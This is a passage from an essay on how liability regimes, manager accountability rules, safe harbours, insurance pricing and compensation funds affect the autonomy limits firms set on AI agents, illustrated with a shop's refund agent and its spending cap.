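The regime doesn't cover an online shop, but it would cover a bank that used a similar agent to refund disputed card payments. The bank's chief operations officer, who answers for its technology, would probably be the named person for the agent's £100 limit. Naming someone removes the temptation to leave a setting blank so that nobody appears to have chosen it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, likewise treats omitting a safeguard as a deliberate choice by the deployer.

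But the manager gets little of the money that a higher limit would earn, so the earlier formula predicts a cautious limit, like the £33 set by the employee with a fifth of the benefit and all the blame. The reasonable-steps test ought to reduce this caution, because a manager who chose £100 carefully should be safe even after a fraud. The test helps less if managers can't tell which steps are reasonable.

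Interviews and surveys suggest that the regime made banks more cautious. The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, draws on interviews with 45 people, mostly at banks and building societies. Firms had tightened their approval of new products, which may have made them more risk-averse. The FCA saw no harm in that if they got the balance right. Many managers were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business. Some firms recalled an early "culture of fear" that had largely gone.

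The journalist Jones reported that the trade body UK Finance surveyed almost 60 senior managers and found that banks had become more cautious about risk, which UK Finance presented as an improvement. In *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) report that some senior people told them managers called in lawyers or avoided risk to "cover your back".

None of this research counted the products that banks dropped or the customers they turned away. Banks had taken too much risk before 2008, so the extra caution may have brought them closer to the right level.

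Regulators' own findings are more favourable. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, reported in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) that 94% of the senior managers surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA warned against reading too much into a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates, and Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the sample was less than a tenth of those firms. An independent survey of bank staff showed a smaller change. The share who believed their leaders took responsibility rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019.

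Most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed for these jobs, despite fears that nobody would want them. Hickman and Brener also found no support for reports that candidates demanded "danger money". Some firms had trouble attracting candidates from information technology and digital services, partly because other employers wanted them too. This difficulty matters for AI because a named manager who doesn't understand agents may restrict them simply to be safe.

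Hickman and Brener's interviewees credited the regime with clearer records of decisions, but some found the paperwork slow and burdensome. The government has begun to simplify the regime. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) describes a first set of changes in April 2026, and reports that the median time to decide on a senior appointment had fallen from 62 days to 28 in a year. The FCA has proposed going further and letting firms simply notify it of some appointments. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that this could let in people with poor records.

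Managers seem to have become more careful even though penalties were rare. Between 2016 and late 2020, the PRA supervised about 7,850 senior posts and opened investigations into 26 people. Even if all 26 held such posts, that is fewer than one post in 1,000 each year. Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, was the first to be punished, losing a combined £1.1 million for trying to identify a whistleblower.

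In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to supervise the bank's main supplier. A manager who relies on a developer's assurance to give an agent wide access could face a similar finding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes from past cases that senior managers must carefully consider what each new AI tool is for.

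The FCA intends to apply the regime to AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance on individual accountability for AI, the law firm Linklaters reports. In November, Rundle (2026) still found that the FCA's published findings on good practice did little to clarify what it expects (*AI exposes senior management accountability gap*). Albu (2026) describes further guidance a week later, which focuses on agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest (*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

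The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, describes a range of human roles, from operating an AI tool, to approving its proposals, to watching it work within agreed limits. The law firm TLT explains that accountability becomes harder to trace as people move from operating towards watching. That gives a nervous manager a reason to keep people approving each refund.

The regime itself doesn't penalise managers for excessive caution. But under the FCA's Consumer Duty, financial firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA could therefore ask the same named manager why a valid refund took three weeks.

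### Two American security chiefs

American authorities have pursued individual security chiefs under general laws. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

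The second case followed a Russian hacking campaign that used software from the company SolarWinds to reach American government agencies. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

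Sullivan's case concerned concealment and Brown's concerned public statements. Neither man faced charges for giving someone too much access, so the cases give a security chief a strong reason to disclose breaches honestly but a much weaker one to set limits that are neither too strict nor too loose. The cases may also discourage frank writing inside firms. The SEC relied heavily on internal messages in which SolarWinds staff criticised the company's security. An engineer who knows this may hesitate to say in an email that the refund agent has an unlimited payment key.

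### Protecting people who report mistakes

A legislature could instead keep the firm liable and protect employees who report errors. Shavell argues that an employer that pays for mistakes and can see the setting has good reason to correct it. But the employer can't correct a setting if employees are afraid to mention it.

A 1974 plane crash shows what can happen when warnings don't spread. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

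Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), removing names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Pilots might trust the scheme less if the FAA ran it, because the FAA also punishes violations. Britain has had a similar independent scheme, CHIRP, since 1982.

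Researchers can't tell from these reports how common a problem is, because filing is voluntary and some people file mainly for the protection. They also can't easily measure how many accidents the schemes have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

A shop clerk could report having approved 300 refunds without reading them, or an engineer could report the unlimited key, before anyone lost money. The trader could still claim against the shop, so the shop would still have a reason to fix the problem. Staff could also report excessive caution, for example by pointing out that nobody has rejected a £15 refund in a year.

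A rule in British finance may discourage such reports. A firm that hires a senior manager must obtain references covering six years of conduct, and the PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained an adverse comment.

### Safe harbours and the standards they fix

A safe harbour protects firms from liability if they follow a stated standard. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) examines two American proposals. One, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from liability when their systems make errors in use by licensed professionals, such as doctors and financial advisers. In return, developers would have to publish and maintain details of how each system behaves and fails. Reckless or fraudulent developers would lose the protection.

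The professional would then be fully responsible, so if an adviser's agent moved a client's savings into the wrong fund, the adviser would pay. That could work well for autonomy limits, because the adviser can usually change them and would now know more about the agent's faults. But a developer that had disclosed a fault would have less reason to fix it. The bill wouldn't protect the developer of the shop's agent, since refund clerks don't need a licence.

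California's SB 813, also proposed in 2025, would have the state attorney general authorise private organisations to audit AI developers. A developer that passed could use its certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Haykel warns that auditors who need customers might compete by being lenient, and that the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. Even a rigorous audit could be out of date within weeks or months.

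A clear safe harbour removes the vagueness that can make guardrail authors too cautious or too lax, but it makes the content of the standard much more important. As with a clear negligence rule, the shop pays nothing if its limit is at or below the standard and pays for all the harm if its limit is higher. It therefore sets its limit at exactly the standard, whether that is £60 or £160. The shop ignores the standard only if the standard is below about £59, because it then makes more money by setting a £100 limit and paying for the harm.

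A standard of £100 that was right at first can also become wrong.

| What happens after the standard is set at £100 | Calibrated limit | Limit the shop sets | Yearly loss from the outdated standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| A better AI model halves the harm at every limit | £133 | £100 | About £4,000 |
| Fraudsters find new tricks and double the harm | £67 | £100 | About £8,000 |

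A shop protected at £100 has no financial reason to respond to either change. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting only shops whose weekly samples show losses below a stated level, or by ending the protection whenever the developer replaces the model. They could also require an accepted safety case for protection.

Medicine offers some evidence on whether such protection changes conduct. From 1992, Maine allowed doctors in several specialties to defend themselves by showing that they had followed approved guidelines. Patients couldn't use a departure from the guidelines against a doctor. Doctors hardly ever used the defence, and the state found no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums. Some doctors may have stopped ordering needless tests without affecting these figures, but the results give little reason to expect much from an optional defence.

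Changes to the general legal standard seem to have had more effect. Many American states once judged doctors by local practice but later switched to a national standard. Michael Frakes found in 2013 that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate. The effect may have been larger because this standard applied in every malpractice case, whereas Maine's doctors had to choose to use the guidelines. If guardrail authors respond in the same way, they will move towards whatever courts treat as normal, even where it doesn't suit their agent.

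Haykel also suggests narrower protection for certified developers, either a cap on their liability or immunity only from their customers' claims. Under the second arrangement, the shop couldn't sue the developer after a fraud, but the traders could, because they never agreed to use the product.

Under both proposals, a developer keeps its protection even if its product is too restrictive. A safe harbour for deployers could avoid this by protecting a shop only if it also pays, for example, 95% of valid refunds within two days.

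### A premium that rises with the spending cap

Insurance can put a price on a refund limit before anyone loses money. Suppose the shop is strictly liable and buys a policy that covers all of its traders' losses. The insurer knows the expected harm at each limit and charges that amount plus 25% for its costs and profit.

| Refund limit | Expected harm a year | Premium | Benefit | Benefit minus premium |
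|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £6,250 | £7,800 | £43,750 | £35,950 |
| £80 | £16,000 | £20,000 | £64,000 | £44,000 |
| £100 | £25,000 | £31,250 | £75,000 | £43,750 |
| £160 | £64,000 | £80,000 | £96,000 | £16,000 |
| £200 | £100,000 | £125,000 | £100,000 | −£25,000 |

The shop does best with a limit of £89, slightly below the calibrated £100 because of the insurer's 25% markup. An employee considering raising the limit from £100 to £110 can see that this would add about £6,600 to the premium but only £4,750 to the benefit. With a flat premium, the shop would set the limit at £200, as it did when the developer charged a flat fee.

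An insurance premium that varies with the limit can correct both limits that are too lax and limits that are too cautious. In the earlier examples, a shop with only £25,000 to lose set a limit of £160, while an owner who feared large losses set £80. If the law required both to buy this policy, both would set £89. The poorer shop could no longer leave its traders unpaid, and the nervous owner would no longer face a large loss.

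The insurer has to base the premium on the right settings, including the cap on each refund, the daily cap, and whether the payment key enforces both. Staff reviews are harder to check, and an insured shop has less reason to pay for careful ones unless it still bears the first part of each loss.

Insurers also know little about new risks, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that they charge extra for uncertainty. If an insurer charged as though the agent did twice as much harm as it does, the shop would set a limit of £67, even without the 25%. Better claims data would lower the premium, but an insurer gets little data on higher limits if its prices discourage every shop from trying them.

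The premium also doesn't reflect the effect on customers of waiting for refunds. The table assumes the shop receives all of the benefit. If a fifth of it goes to customers as faster refunds, and the shop ignores that part, the limit falls from £89 to £78.

### What insurers excluded and what they covered

Insurers have had to decide whether to cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

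Excluding AI from a firm's insurance may lead the firm to set stricter limits on its agents. A policy written before agents were common may cover their mistakes for a premium that doesn't depend on what they can do, in effect a flat premium. Once the insurer excludes AI, a firm that can pay has to bear those losses itself, but one that can't will leave its victims with the loss and may set a higher limit. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so Verisk's exclusions would matter more for an agent that controls machinery than for one that pays refunds.

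AI agents are also hard to insure because many of them can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 25% chance a year of a £100,000 fraud. If the frauds are unrelated, the total will be close to £250 million every year. But if all the shops use the same AI model and one trick works on every agent, the total could be £1 billion. The insurer must either hold enough money to cover such a year, which raises premiums, or exclude losses with a shared cause.

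In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced an insurance policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than its initial tests suggested. The policy covers a decline in an agent's accuracy, but does little to price the risk of a limit that was set too high from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in July 2025, combines a safety standard for agents with audits and insurance. An auditor that shares the cost of claims has more reason to be strict than one that, like SB 813's auditors might, only collects a fee.

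### Nuclear pools and very large losses

A nuclear accident could cost more than any one insurer can pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy insurance, currently $500 million for each site, from a group of insurers that pool their money. If the damage exceeded that amount, every operator in the country would have to contribute, which would raise the total to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, but victims of a serious accident don't have to prove that the operator was careless.

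Trout proposes similar rules for developers of the most capable AI models. The developer alone would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, up to a maximum amount, and would have to insure against it. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so if the maximum is well above its assets and insurance covers the difference, victims can recover more than they could under unlimited liability. Trout doubts that a maximum far above $200 billion would lead to more care, and thinks it would simply discourage development.

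Sole developer liability is easier to insure, but it exempts deployers, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does. The developer's insurer would therefore have to insist on contracts that limit what customers can let their agents do.

Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect reactors and share recommendations with the operators. The operators also have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator. Trout says this led to the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

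Trout calls the nuclear arrangements successful, but it is hard to know how much of that success is due to insurance. The insurance pools already existed when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the operators founded their institute only afterwards. The government regulator also inspects every plant. Trout accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

An insurer that covers only nuclear accidents has little reason to avoid excessive precautions, because it loses nothing when a reactor stands idle. A mutual insurer has more balanced incentives because the policyholders who own it also lose revenue when they can't run their plants. Firms that use AI agents could also form a mutual insurer, and they would bear the cost if it demanded unreasonably low limits.

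### The vaccine fund and harms that are hard to trace

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over injuries blamed on the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, much as DuPont later stopped supplying implant makers. Patients often couldn't prove that the vaccine had caused their injuries, and manufacturers couldn't easily disprove it. In 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays without requiring proof of fault. For listed injuries that appear within a set time after vaccination, patients don't have to prove the cause either. The programme has paid more than $4 billion, according to Haykel.

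Congress wanted to keep vaccine manufacturers in the market, so the fund addressed a form of excessive caution. But manufacturers pay a fixed tax on each dose, currently 75 cents for every disease it prevents, regardless of how safe their vaccine is. The tax therefore gives them no reason to make it safer. The government's approval process has to ensure safety instead, and most AI agents go through nothing comparable. If every shop paid the same annual fee into a fund for defrauded traders and owed nothing else, each would set a limit of £200.

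A fund can pay quickly without removing the incentive to take care. Haykel points to the American oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever caused the spill. A fund for agents could start with a narrow group of claims, such as unauthorised payments, and collect the data that insurers need. It could pay the trader £1,900 within a week and then bill the shop. If it also paid customers whose valid refunds arrived late, and billed the shop for those payments, the shop would have to consider both kinds of mistake when it set the limit.
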